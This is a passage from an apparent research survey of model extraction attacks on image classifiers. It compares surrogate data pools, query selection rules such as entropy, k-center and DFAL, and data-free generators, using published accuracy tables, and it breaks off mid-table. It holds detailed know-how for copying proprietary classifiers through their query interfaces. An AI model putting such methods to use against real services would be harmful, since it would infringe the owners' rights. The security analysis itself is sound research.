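The reviewers had to work out most of these classifications from the experiments. Few papers state their assumptions about the attacker, and some state assumptions that their experiments don't follow.

### An unused part of the target's dataset

Suppose a researcher trains a target model on half of CIFAR-10 and attacks it with the other half. The attacker's images are new to the target, but they come from the same source and show the same ten classes. Oliynyk and colleagues count them as original data because they are much closer to the training images than typical problem-domain data. They accept that others might reserve "original" for the exact training images.

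Researchers sometimes run Knockoff Nets with surrogate data from the same dataset the target was trained on. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) trains the target on 60% of each dataset, gives the attacker another 20%, and tests on the remaining 20%. It uses Knockoff Nets with the adaptive strategy and the loss reward. Accuracy in this set-up shows how well the training procedure copies a target when the attacker has data from the same dataset. It is not evidence that the attack would work with arbitrary images, which Knockoff Nets is known for using.

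### Measuring overlap between classes

For pools from other sources, Orekondy and colleagues measured how many of the target's classes the pool covers. If $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of the target's classes and $\mathcal{Z}$ the set of the pool's labels,

$$\text{overlap} = 100 \times \frac{|\mathcal{K} \cap \mathcal{Z}|}{|\mathcal{K}|}.$$

Knockoff Nets matches pool labels to target classes by hand. A pool label matches a target class if it means the same thing or names a type of it, so "maltese dog" in the pool matches "dog" in the target. A broader pool label does not match a narrower target class. For example, ImageNet's single "hummingbird" class matches none of the bird classifier's three hummingbird species. The paper therefore describes its overlap figures as a soft lower bound.

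| Target | Classes | Matched in ImageNet | Matched in OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 256 | 108 (42%) | 114 (44%) |
| CUBS200 | 200 | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Indoor67 | 67 | 10 (15%) | 4 (6%) |
| Diabetic5 | 5 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |

Class overlap poorly predicts how well the attack works. With random queries, the Indoor67 copy was better with OpenImages than with ImageNet (0.93× against 0.89×), although OpenImages covers fewer than half as many of Indoor67's classes. The bird classifier has almost no overlap with ImageNet, yet its copy also reached 0.89×. ImageNet contains dozens of bird species, and pictures of other species still show beaks, wings and plumage.

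Labels also leave out other things in the picture. A photograph labelled "sky" may contain an aeroplane, and one labelled "road" may show several cars.

### Is ImageNet unrelated to CIFAR-10?

The formula gives two very different answers for CIFAR-10 and the 1,000 ImageNet classes. By exact name the overlap is 0%, because ImageNet has no class called simply "dog", "ship" or "truck". Its classes are more specific. Under the rule that a type of dog counts as a dog, the overlap is 90%:

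| CIFAR-10 class | Matching ImageNet classes | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| airplane | airliner, warplane | 2 |
| automobile | convertible, minivan, sports car and others | 9 |
| bird | goldfinch, junco, ostrich and others | 59 |
| cat | tabby, Persian cat, Siamese cat and others | 5 |
| deer | none | 0 |
| dog | individual breeds | 118 |
| frog | bullfrog, tree frog, tailed frog | 3 |
| horse | sorrel (a reddish-brown horse) | 1 |
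| ship | container ship, ocean liner, schooner and others | 5 |
| truck | garbage truck, tow truck, fire engine and others | 5 |

Some of the counts depend on judgement, such as whether an ambulance is an automobile, but the overlap of nine classes out of ten does not. Deer is the only class missing from ImageNet, where the closest animals are antelopes such as the impala and the gazelle.

The matching classes make up about a fifth of ImageNet, so 50,000 images drawn at random would include roughly 10,000 pictures of objects that CIFAR-10 classifiers recognise. Nearly 6,000 of them would be dogs and only about 50 would be horses. The overlap formula doesn't reflect this imbalance because it gives "dog" and "horse" equal weight.

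Oliynyk and colleagues would still classify ImageNet as non-problem-domain data here. When a pool shares some content with the target's task, they classify it by the majority of its images. In every such paper they reviewed, more than half the images came from outside the task, as do about four-fifths of ImageNet's. A pool can cover nine-tenths of the target's classes and still consist mostly of irrelevant images, because coverage is the share of the target's classes found in the pool, while their classification depends on the share of the pool's images that belong to the task.

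An attacker who uses ImageNet has therefore not chosen images for the CIFAR-10 task, but it is wrong to call those images unrelated to it. *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022), a study of how to detect extraction attacks, even used ImageNet pictures to represent the queries of legitimate users of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The pictures came from STL-10, a dataset with ten classes, nine of which are also in CIFAR-10, and *HODA* removed the tenth, monkeys. STL-10 can include deer because it draws on the full ImageNet collection. It would also be wrong to call TinyImageNet unrelated to CIFAR-10, since its 200 classes come from ImageNet.

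### CIFAR-100 with and without related classes

CIFAR-100 is a common pool for attacks on CIFAR-10 because its images have the same size and style, and no class appears in both sets. However, the overlap depends on how broadly the classes are defined. CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks, which are trucks in ordinary English but which CIFAR-10 deliberately leaves out, and tigers, which a zoologist would call cats. Counting both as matches would raise the overlap from 0% to 20% of CIFAR-10's classes. CIFAR-100 also includes buses and wolves, which match no CIFAR-10 class but look much like trucks and dogs.

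In *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) kept only 40 of the 100 classes to get a pool with less in common. These classes cover food containers, household appliances, furniture, large outdoor structures, natural scenery, flowers, fruit and vegetables, and trees. They also tested a pool of just ten of these classes: plate, rose, castle, keyboard, house, forest, road, television, bottle and wardrobe. Neither pool has an animal or vehicle class.

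Knockoff Nets copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that had 82.5% accuracy and used an older architecture called AlexNet. The copy reached 65.7% accuracy (0.80× the target's) with images from the 40 classes and 46.6% (0.56×) with images from the ten. A copier can thus learn a fair amount about cats and lorries from pictures of bottles and trees, but it learns more when the pictures are more varied.

However, the larger pool has more images as well as more variety, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, which gives the larger pool 20,000 images and the smaller one 5,000. Sanyal and colleagues also give no result for the full CIFAR-100 against the same target, so it is impossible to say how much removing the animals and vehicles weakened the attack.

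### Generators trained on real images

The hardest distinction to make is between surrogate-data and data-free attacks. An attacker can train an image generator on real photographs, then query the target with the generator's output. Strictly, this attack depends on real images as much as Knockoff Nets does. Oliynyk and colleagues still call it data-free if the attacker trains the substitute only on generated images. They reason that attackers with no photographs of their own often start from a public pretrained generator, which depends on someone else's photographs.

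DFMS-HL, an attack proposed by Sanyal and colleagues, blurs the line between data-free and surrogate-data attacks. The attacker trains a generator to make images resembling a set of "proxy" images, such as photographs from 40 of the CIFAR-100 classes. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from proxy images, and the generator learns to fool it. At the start, the attacker also trains a preliminary substitute on a mixture of generated and proxy images. The attacker then trains the final substitute from scratch on generated images alone, so the attack meets the definition of data-free, even though the target has already labelled real photographs for the attacker.

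The choice of proxy images affects the result. Against a ResNet-34 target with 95.59% accuracy, and using only hard labels, DFMS-HL reached 92.06% with the 40 unrelated classes and 85.53% with the ten. With computer-drawn greyscale triangles, rectangles and ellipses, it reached 84.51%, only one point less than with the ten photographic classes. In further tests on CIFAR-10, pictures of house numbers gave 84.83%, celebrity faces 85.82%, and TinyImageNet 92.26%. The two most varied pools, TinyImageNet and the 40 classes, gave the best results.

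A generator can also get better results from a narrow pool than direct queries can. Black-Box Ripper, an earlier attack that searches a generator's possible outputs for images the target classifies confidently, reached 77.9% against the AlexNet target using the ten classes, compared with 46.6% for Knockoff Nets with the same pool. The generator lets the attacker move from plates and castles towards images that resemble the target's own classes. Sanyal and colleagues list both attacks as using soft labels, so more detailed answers from the target do not explain the difference.

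Public text-to-image generators complicate the classification further. An attacker who used one to make pictures of frogs and lorries would be running a data-free attack under the rule of Oliynyk and colleagues, yet the pictures would be closer to CIFAR-10 than most of ImageNet is. The attacker would have to know the classes, which Knockoff Nets does not assume. The prompts would therefore be a better guide to the attacker's advantage than the label "data-free".

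### Copycat CNN and composite images

*Copycat CNN*, published earlier in 2018 by Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues, also used photographs from outside the target's domain, as Knockoff Nets did. The attacker sends random, unlabelled images to the target and trains a copy on the hard labels it returns. For each target, the researchers compared a pool of images from outside the problem domain with a pool that also included images from within it. The targets recognised facial expressions, everyday objects and pedestrian crossings.

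With the non-problem-domain images, every copy reached at least 93.7% of its target's performance. Adding problem-domain images raised the minimum to 98.6%. These tasks have few classes, so a hard label is more useful than it would be for classifying 200 bird species.

Mosafi, David and Netanyahu (2019) changed the images themselves. Their attack, in *Stealing Knowledge from Protected Deep Neural Networks Using Composite Unlabeled Data*, blends pairs of unlabelled pictures into composites. If $x_a$ and $x_b$ are two images from the pool and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1, a composite is

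$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda x_a + (1 - \lambda)\, x_b.$$

These composites are useful when the target returns only hard labels. Suppose the target labels $x_a$ "dog" and $x_b$ "truck". As $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0, the label must change at some point. The copier can use composites on either side of that change to locate a class boundary, which it could not do with the original photographs alone.

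Blending also removes the limit on the size of the pool. With 50,000 photographs, an attacker can form about 1.25 billion pairs and blend each at many values of $\lambda$, although every composite still requires a query. Oliynyk and colleagues classify the attack as non-problem-domain rather than data-free, which is consistent with their rule because the substitute learns from mixtures of real photographs.

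### How much the pool changes the result

In *MAZE*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) ran Knockoff Nets on four targets as a baseline for their own attack. For each target, they queried it with the training images of another dataset, then trained a substitute from random weights. They also tried querying with random noise for comparison.

| Target | Target accuracy | Pool | Copy from pool | Copy from noise |
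|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.25% | CIFAR-10 | 92.77% (0.97×) | 77.68% (0.82×) |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 97.43% | CIFAR-10 | 89.86% (0.92×) | 18.61% (0.19×) |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | CIFAR-100 | 82.56% (0.89×) | 10.00% (0.11×) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 91.04% | MNIST | 47.26% (0.52×) | 37.59% (0.41×) |

Kariyappa and colleagues report 0.41× in their text for the attack on Fashion-MNIST with MNIST digits, but their results table gives that figure for noise. The correct figure for MNIST is 0.52× (47.26 divided by 91.04).

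They attribute the low figure to digits and clothes looking different, and the good result on CIFAR-10 to its similarity to CIFAR-100. But similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the attacker made the best copy in the table, of a house-number classifier, using pictures of animals and vehicles. That classifier is easy to copy, since even pure noise gave 0.82×. But pictures of animals and vehicles also gave 0.92× on a traffic-sign classifier, which is harder to copy, since noise gave only 0.19×.

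Orekondy and colleagues tested the reverse case. They copied an MNIST digit classifier using several pools, including Fashion-MNIST, and every copy reached 0.98× the target's accuracy. Clothes and digits look equally different in either direction, yet digits were not enough to copy a clothing classifier. The contrast is not exact, because the studies used different substitutes and MNIST is an easier task, but it suggests that a pool needs to be at least as varied as the images the target must tell apart. Pictures of clothes contain edges, textures and shades of grey, while MNIST contains little besides white strokes on black.

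Sadeghzadeh and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of pools because they changed only the pool, keeping the target and the number of queries fixed. Their two targets were ResNet-18 networks, one with 94.36% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the other with 76.38% on CIFAR-100. Each attack made 50,000 random queries, and they assumed the attacker knew the target's architecture and training settings. The table gives the copies' accuracy, with agreement in brackets.

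| Target | Pool | Soft labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 79.86% (81.36%) | 66.88% (67.98%) |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 78.86% (80.18%) | 71.29% (72.43%) |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 51.09% (54.59%) | 23.20% (24.72%) |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 60.36% (64.90%) | 32.88% (34.58%) |

For the CIFAR-10 target with soft labels, the choice between the two pools made a difference of only one point. For the CIFAR-100 target, TinyImageNet beat CIFAR-10 by more than nine points with either kind of label. A pool with only ten kinds of object gives a copier little help in telling 100 classes apart, even when its images match the target's in size and style.

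The choice of pool mattered more with hard labels for the CIFAR-10 target, where TinyImageNet's lead grew to 4.4 points. This is probably because a soft label gives the copier some information about every class, whatever the picture shows, while a hard label mainly gives information about the class the target chose. With hard labels, the pool therefore has to contain images that the target will assign to each class.

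The same study tested whether a few images of the right kind work better than many of the wrong kind. The attacker had 500 images from the CIFAR-10 test set and altered them repeatedly, by the method of Papernot and colleagues, to make 50,000 queries. These slightly altered versions add little variety to the original 500. With soft labels, the copy reached 41.00%, and an improved version of the method reached 43.33%. Both are far below the 79% to 80% from surrogate photographs.

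The researchers trained all these target models themselves, which may make copying look easier than it is. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SECURITYNET*, collected 910 image classifiers that other people had published, covering 42 datasets, and attacked many of them. Among models built to perform well, the attack was less successful the better the target was at its own task, so a surrogate pool that works against a weak target may not work as well against a strong one. They also found that researchers often attack weak targets. In well-known papers on such attacks, CIFAR-100 targets averaged 69.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for the published models. The CIFAR-100 target of Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, at 76.38%, is close to the average for the published models.

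### What the target adds when the attacker has the right images

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that an attacker's need to collect relevant images undermines the usual case for extraction. Research on these attacks commonly assumes that the attacker saves the cost of both collecting and labelling data. The paper finds that successful attacks often depend on images from the target's own distribution. The attacker must already have collected these, so the attack saves only the cost of labelling. In the paper's experiments, access to such images mattered more than the method for choosing queries.

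Even if the argument holds, copying a classifier still saves money where labels are expensive, as they are for retinal scans. The argument is weaker against the Knockoff Nets results with ImageNet, where nearly all the pictures showed something other than the bird classifier's 200 species. ImageNet's own labels could not have taught the copy to recognise most of those species, so it must have learned to do so from the target.

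CIFAR-10 is a more doubtful case because ImageNet covers nine of its ten classes. An attacker who holds ImageNet could relabel its airliners as airplanes and its tabbies as cats, then train a classifier for those nine classes without querying the target. High accuracy after querying the target with ImageNet therefore does not by itself show how much the target contributed. A suitable control would be to train the same substitute on the relabelled images and report the difference in accuracy.

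Orekondy and colleagues came close to such a control for original data when they queried each target with its own training images. The Caltech256 copy was 3.8 points more accurate than its target, which had learned from the true labels, and the bird copy was 6.2 points less accurate. Soft labels apparently worked better than true labels in the first case and worse in the second. But the targets, unlike the copies, were also trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, so the labels may not explain all of the difference.

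### Attacks without a pool

A data-free attacker generates query images instead of finding a suitable pool of them. In MAZE, an attack by Kariyappa and colleagues, a generator turns random numbers into images. The substitute learns to match the target's soft labels on these images, while the generator learns to produce images on which the two disagree, so that the queries keep covering what the substitute has yet to learn. To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how changing an image would change the target's output. Because the target's weights are hidden, the attacker estimates this by changing each image slightly in $m$ random directions and querying the target on the results.

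These extra queries are expensive. If the attacker works with $B_0$ images at a time and alternates $N_G$ training steps for the generator with $N_C$ for the substitute, each round costs

$$B_0\,\big(N_G(m+1) + N_C\big)$$

queries. With the settings of Kariyappa and colleagues, this is $128 \times (1 \times 11 + 5) = 2{,}048$, of which 1,408 go to training the generator. The full attack uses 30 million queries. It produced a CIFAR-10 copy with 89.85% accuracy, against 82.56% for Knockoff Nets with CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images. The gain of seven points thus took 600 times as many queries. At $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries, the bill would rise from between $50 and $100 to between $30,000 and $60,000.

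Other data-free attacks need fewer queries, but still millions. Sanyal and colleagues report that DFME, which works on the same principle as MAZE, reached 88.10% accuracy with 20 million queries against a ResNet-34 target whose own accuracy was 95.5%. Their own attack, DFMS-HL, needs about 8 million because it uses the substitute's gradients instead of estimating the target's. In the same comparison, MAZE reached only 45.60%, about half of what Kariyappa and colleagues had obtained on a smaller ResNet-20 target. Data-free results evidently depend a lot on the target and the set-up.

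An attack needs far fewer queries if the attacker has even a small number of the target's training images. With 100 of these images to guide the generator, Kariyappa and colleagues' attack needed 2 to 24 times fewer queries, and its copies reached 0.97 to 1.0 times the accuracy of their targets.

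## Choosing which images to query

An attacker who has ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs but is limited to 10,000 queries can send the target fewer than 1% of them. In Knockoff Nets, choosing images at random worked nearly as well as an adaptive strategy unless the pool contained the target's own training images. The adaptive strategy also needed labeled images. Later attacks needed no labels and used the partly trained substitute model to choose queries.

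### Active learning with a model as the labeller

Pool-based active learning is a way to train a classifier when examples are plentiful but labels are expensive. The learner trains a model on a few labelled examples, uses it to score the rest of the pool, requests labels for the most promising examples, and trains again. Usually a person supplies the labels, and the pool contains the kind of examples that the finished model will classify.

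In model extraction, the target model supplies the labels, and the image pool comes from a different distribution than the target's training data. A bird expert would decline to name a species for a photograph of a toaster, but a bird classifier always outputs one, and the attacker has to learn from such labels. The images that most confuse the model may also lie near a part of the decision boundary that does not matter for the task, as with the uncertainty reward in Knockoff Nets.

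Shafran and colleagues illustrate the problem with a target that separates two classes by a straight line through the origin. The attacker only has to estimate the line's slope, and can do so from queries anywhere along it. If the boundary instead follows a different line on each side of the range of inputs that matters for the task, an attacker who does not know where that range begins and ends must estimate five numbers. With two lines on each side, the attacker must estimate nine. The attacker cannot tell from the substitute's uncertainty which part of the boundary matters.

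### ActiveThief step by step

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ACTIVETHIEF*, used active learning to copy classifiers with unlabelled public photographs. Their attack runs in a loop:

1. The attacker draws a random seed set from the pool.
2. The attacker sends the new images to the target and records the answers.
3. The attacker trains a substitute from scratch on all the answers so far.
4. The attacker runs the substitute on every image not yet sent, which costs no queries, and records its probabilities.
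5. A selection rule picks the next batch from these probabilities or from further tests on the substitute, and the attacker returns to step 2.

Pal and colleagues reserve 20% of the query budget for validation images, which they use to decide when to stop training. Another 10% goes to the seed set, and the rest is split over ten rounds. With 10,000 queries, that means 2,000 validation images, 1,000 seeds and 700 images per round. Selecting images this way takes more computing time because the attacker has to run training eleven times instead of once. Using 20 rounds instead of ten raised agreement on CIFAR-10 only from 64.20% to 64.23%.

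### The selection rules

The *entropy* rule, which Pal and colleagues call the uncertainty strategy, picks the images on which the substitute is least sure. If $q_k(x)$ is the substitute's probability for class $k$ on image $x$, the score is

$$H(q(x)) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k(x) \log q_k(x).$$

The score is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The uncertainty reward that Orekondy and colleagues tested depended instead on the target's uncertainty, which the attacker learns only by querying the target.

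The *k-center* rule aims for variety. It picks the image whose predicted probabilities are furthest from those of any image already sent:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in U} \; \min_{c \in C} \; \lVert q(x) - q(c) \rVert_2^2,$$

where $U$ is the set of unsent images and $C$ the set of images already sent or picked. After each pick, the attacker moves $x^*$ from $U$ to $C$ and applies the formula again until the batch is full.

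Suppose a substitute classifies images as cat, dog or ship. The attacker has already sent two images, with predicted probabilities of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) for those classes, and can send two of the four that remain.

| Image | Cat | Dog | Ship | Entropy | Distance to nearest sent image | Distance after picking C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | **1.05** | 0.015 | 0.015 |
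| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | **0.90** | 0.045 | **0.045** |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.39 | **0.960** | picked |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.845 | 0.005 |

The entropy rule picks A and B. The k-center rule first picks C, which looks like a ship and is unlike anything sent so far. D was nearly as far from the images already sent, but it is so similar to C that picking C reduces its distance to 0.005, so the second pick is B. The entropy rule doesn't check for near-duplicates, so if the pool held ten images like A, it would pick them all before B.

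A third rule, *DFAL* (DeepFool-based active learning), measures how close an image is to a boundary by how much its pixels must change to cross it. For each unsent image, the attacker uses an algorithm called DeepFool to search for a small change that makes the substitute switch class. The attacker then sends the target the original versions of the images that needed the least change. Because DFAL can also pick near-duplicates, Pal and colleagues added a combined rule that shortlists images with DFAL and then picks from them with k-center.

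### ActiveThief's results on CIFAR-10

The target was a custom convolutional network with three blocks of layers, not a ResNet. Pal and colleagues gave the substitute the same architecture so that this choice would not affect the comparison between selection rules. The pool was 120,000 downsized ImageNet photographs, and the target returned only hard labels. The table shows how often the substitute agreed with the target on CIFAR-10's test images.

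| Queries | Random | Entropy | k-center | DFAL | DFAL with k-center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63.75% | 63.36% | 64.20% | 62.49% | 61.52% |
| 15,000 | 68.93% | 69.45% | 70.95% | 68.37% | 71.14% |
| 20,000 | 71.38% | 72.99% | 72.97% | 71.52% | 73.47% |
| 25,000 | 75.33% | 74.22% | 74.71% | 77.41% | 74.23% |
| 30,000 | 76.82% | 76.75% | 78.26% | 77.00% | 78.36% |

All 120,000 images gave 84.99%, while 100,000 images of random noise gave 10.62%, about the same as guessing.

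The selection rule made little difference. At 10,000 queries, random sampling beat three of the four rules and trailed k-center by 0.45 points. Averaged over the five budgets, k-center gained 1.0 point over random sampling, the combined rule 0.5, and entropy and DFAL 0.1 each. Raising the number of random queries from 10,000 to 30,000 helped far more, adding 13 points. Pal and colleagues describe the agreement from 30% of the pool as comparable to that from all of it, but on CIFAR-10 the best result with 30,000 queries is 6.6 points below the full-pool result.

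Pal and colleagues give one figure per setting, so their table does not show how much a result would change if they repeated the attack. Some of their results suggest that the variation is not negligible. DFAL gained 5.9 points between 20,000 and 25,000 queries, then lost 0.4 at 30,000, although more queries should help. The paper also reports 81.57% for a substitute of the same architecture trained on the "full thief dataset", 3.4 points below the figure for 120,000 images. A later comparison of attacks lists the 81.57% as a result for 100,000 queries, so the size of the pool may explain part of the gap.

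Pal and colleagues defend selection by pointing out that random sampling was not the best method on any dataset. It missed first place at all five budgets on CIFAR-10, MNIST and GTSRB (German traffic signs). If all five methods were equally good and the 15 experiments were independent, this would happen about 4% of the time ($0.8^{15} \approx 0.04$). The CIFAR-10 results alone are weak evidence, because random sampling would miss first place at all five budgets about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). The clearest gains were on traffic signs, where k-center beat random sampling at every budget, by 2.1 to 4.1 points.

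The adaptive strategy of Knockoff Nets produced similar-sized gains in the open world, with an average of 1.9 points of accuracy across three targets. Those figures also came from single runs.

On CIFAR-10, the selection strategies did not produce more effective adversarial examples than random selection. The target misclassified 85.76% of the examples crafted on a substitute trained with randomly chosen images, compared with 84.25% to 85.26% for k-center, DFAL and the combined rule. On MNIST, DFAL raised the rate from 49.77% to 59.55%.

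### Marich and the spread between runs

Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, repeated their attacks and reported the spread. Their method also needs only hard labels. It begins with a random seed set and then applies three filters in every round:

1. The entropy rule picks a shortlist of $M$ images from the pool.
2. For each of these, the attacker computes how the entropy would change with each pixel, sorts the images into as many clusters as there are classes, and keeps a fraction $\gamma_1$ near the cluster centres. This removes images that confuse the substitute in the same way.
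3. The attacker looks back at the images already sent, finds those on which the substitute matches the target worst, and keeps the fraction $\gamma_2$ of the remaining candidates that most resemble them.

The third filter has to use past queries because the attacker can't know whether the substitute is wrong about an image until the target labels it. With $n_0$ seeds and $T$ rounds, the attack uses $n_0 + \gamma_1\gamma_2 M T$ queries.

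Karmakar and Basu derive the filters from a single objective. They want the substitute's predictions to follow the same distribution as the target's, and show that this leads to maximising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), q(x))\big] + H(q(x)),$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss between the target's label and the substitute's probabilities. The second term matches the first filter. The first term fits less well. Taken literally, an attacker who chose queries to maximise it would pick images on which the substitute already matches the target, whereas Marich seeks out images on which the two differ. The case for Marich therefore rests on its results more than on the derivation.

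In the CIFAR-10 test, the target was a ResNet with 91.82% accuracy, and every method used 8,429 ImageNet queries. Karmakar and Basu trained two kinds of substitute, a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 that started from pretrained weights. They tested two further rules based on the substitute's probabilities. *Least confidence* picks the images with the lowest top probability, and *margin* picks those with the smallest gap between the top two. The table gives accuracy and its standard deviation between runs.

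| Rule | Small network | Pretrained ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.66 ± 2.58% | 70.49 ± 2.02% |
| Entropy | 40.11 ± 1.94% | 69.92 ± 1.54% |
| k-center | 37.21 ± 3.41% | 70.67 ± 0.12% |
| Least confidence | 42.05 ± 1.38% | 70.26 ± 1.44% |
| Margin | 41.27 ± 0.85% | 70.66 ± 2.29% |
| Marich | 56.11 ± 1.34% | 71.65 ± 0.88% |

With the small network, Marich beat random sampling by 15 points, far more than chance could explain. With the pretrained ResNet-18, its lead was only 1.2 points, less than the spread of random sampling alone. Even averaged over ten runs, as in the paper's accuracy graphs, this lead is less than two standard errors.

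The standard rules did no better than random sampling with either substitute. None beat it by more than 1.4 points, and k-center did 3.4 points worse with the small network. If ActiveThief's results also varied by about two points, most of the differences in its CIFAR-10 table are too small to be evidence for any rule.

The choice of substitute mattered more than the choice of images. With random queries, switching from the small network to the pretrained ResNet-18 added 30 points, twice as much as Marich added to the small network. Marich's gain on the ResNet-18 was small, probably because a pretrained network already detects useful features and so depends less on which images it is trained on next.

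Marich also did well on simpler targets. Karmakar and Basu used it to copy a logistic-regression classifier of MNIST digits by sending 1,863 pictures of handwritten letters. The copy reached 73.98% accuracy, compared with 46.91% for random sampling, and this 27-point gain is much larger than the spread of about six points for each method. A small convolutional network trained on MNIST was easier to copy, and Marich's lead was 4.3 points.

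### SwiftThief and the images left unsent

ActiveThief uses the unsent images only as candidates for the next round. *SwiftThief* (Lee, Han and Lee, 2024) also trains the substitute on them, using contrastive learning. The attacker makes two altered versions of an image, for example by cropping it in different ways, and trains the substitute to give both a similar internal representation. This needs no label, so the substitute can learn general visual features from 50,000 images that are never sent to the target.

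SwiftThief also pulls together the representations of different images that the target has labelled, most strongly when the target gives two images similar probabilities and is confident about both. A third part of the training loss penalises representations that change sharply when an image is altered slightly, with more weight on classes that the target has rarely predicted.

Rare classes are also the concern of SwiftThief's selection rule. When a target labels images from outside its domain, it may put most of them in a few classes and leave the substitute with almost no examples of the others. Lee and colleagues found that ActiveThief's queries had this problem. Their attack starts with a random batch and continues with the entropy rule. Near the end, it switches to images that seem likely to fall in the rarest class. If $R$ is the set of images that the target has put in that class,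 and $r(x)$ is the substitute's internal representation of image $x$, the score is

$$s(x) = \sum_{x_i \in R} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert r(x) - r(x_i) \rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. An unsent image scores highly if it lies close to many members of $R$.

The attacker switches when the remaining queries are no more than the number needed to bring the rare classes up to the average. Suppose the attacker has sent 27,000 of 30,000 images to a ten-class target, an average of 2,700 per class, and two rare classes have 1,200 each. Bringing both up to the average would take $2 \times 1{,}500 = 3{,}000$ queries, which is the number left, so the attacker switches.

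Lee and colleagues tested SwiftThief on ResNet-18 classifiers for five tasks, using ImageNet as the pool, soft labels and ResNet-18 substitutes. On CIFAR-10, the target had 94.46% accuracy, and SwiftThief's copy reached 79.73% after 30,000 queries. In their runs of earlier attacks, Knockoff Nets reached 56.12%, ActiveThief reached 59.92%, and the best, which also uses contrastive learning, reached 73.68%. With hard labels, SwiftThief's lead was much smaller, with 67.70% against 66.56% for the best competitor.

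Little of the improvement came from choosing better queries. Lee and colleagues added the parts of SwiftThief one at a time and averaged the accuracy over the five tasks:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None of the new parts | 72.22% |
| + contrastive learning on labelled images | 79.62% |
| + contrastive learning on unsent images | 85.46% |
| + extra penalty for rare classes | 86.76% |
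| + selection of rare classes | 88.09% |

The selection rule contributed 1.3 of the 15.9 points. Its share on CIFAR-10 may be even smaller, because the queries for that target were less unbalanced than those for the other four targets.

Other recent attacks also combine selection with changes to training. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), *AugSteal* (2024) filters the pool with a method that highlights the parts of an image that led to a prediction, then applies active selection and blends images for training. The same survey describes *Army of Thieves* (2024), which chooses images on which several substitutes disagree. *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) uses selection methods from earlier attacks to train a first substitute. A second substitute then learns from the target's hard labels, the first substitute's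 probabilities, and unlabelled images. This attack, too, corrects for an uneven spread of classes in the target's answers.

### Active learning on generated images

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, tested a modified version of ActiveThief's selection on a pool of 45,000 images from a text-to-image generator. The images were meant to resemble CIFAR-10's classes, so the pool was much closer to the target's task than ImageNet is. The substitute was a pretrained ResNet-18. The three CIFAR-10 targets were two ResNet-34s and a SimpleNet, a smaller convolutional network, and all returned hard labels. The table gives the substitute's accuracy with random sampling, then with active learning.

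| Queries | SimpleNet | ResNet-34 from random weights | Pretrained ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66.20% → 64.62% | 66.06% → 68.30% | 66.83% → 68.02% |
| 5,000 | 71.11% → 70.65% | 69.44% → 72.75% | 71.97% → 69.86% |
| 10,000 | 73.04% → 76.64% | 73.72% → 78.51% | 70.46% → 75.39% |
| 20,000 | 76.72% → 77.98% | 76.31% → 78.91% | 69.01% → 73.47% |

Active learning improved nine of the twelve results, and the average gain over all twelve was 2.0 points. The largest gains, 3.6 to 4.9 points, came at 10,000 queries. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that with smaller budgets the seed set is too small to train a substitute that can rank images usefully. With larger budgets the attacker has less choice about which images to send, and at 45,000 queries it sends the whole pool under any selection rule.

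These are the best results for selection on a CIFAR-10 ResNet target with a pretrained substitute, but part of the gain may be noise. Against the pretrained ResNet-34, the copy's accuracy with random sampling fell from 71.97% at 5,000 queries to 69.01% at 20,000. More random images should not make the copy worse, so the figures at larger budgets are probably low by chance, which makes active learning look better by comparison. Measured against 71.97%, the gain at 20,000 queries would be 1.5 points instead of 4.5. The improvement at 10,000 queries is more convincing because it appeared with all three targets.

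In the same experiments, using more relevant images improved the ResNet-34 trained from random weights more than active learning did. Active learning raised its accuracy at 10,000 queries by 4.8 points, to 78.51%. Random images from CINIC-10, another dataset with CIFAR-10's ten classes, gave 84.83%, and random images from CIFAR-10 itself gave 92.01%. This supports the view of Shafran and colleagues that an attacker's access to relevant images matters more than the rule for choosing among them.

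## How much information each prediction gives

How much an attacker learns from the same images depends on how much of each prediction the service returns. Oliynyk and colleagues cite six papers that compared soft labels (the probability of each class) with hard labels (only the top class), and all six found that soft labels produce better copies. In some experiments, using hard labels barely reduced the copy's accuracy, while in others it reduced accuracy by more than half.

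### One image and two possible answers

Suppose an attacker sends a CIFAR-10 classifier a photograph of a fox, which belongs to none of its ten classes. The table shows two made-up answers from the classifier, the hard label that both would be reduced to, and the probabilities that the substitute currently assigns to the photograph. The six classes not shown always have a probability of 0.

| | Dog | Cat | Deer | Horse |
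|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
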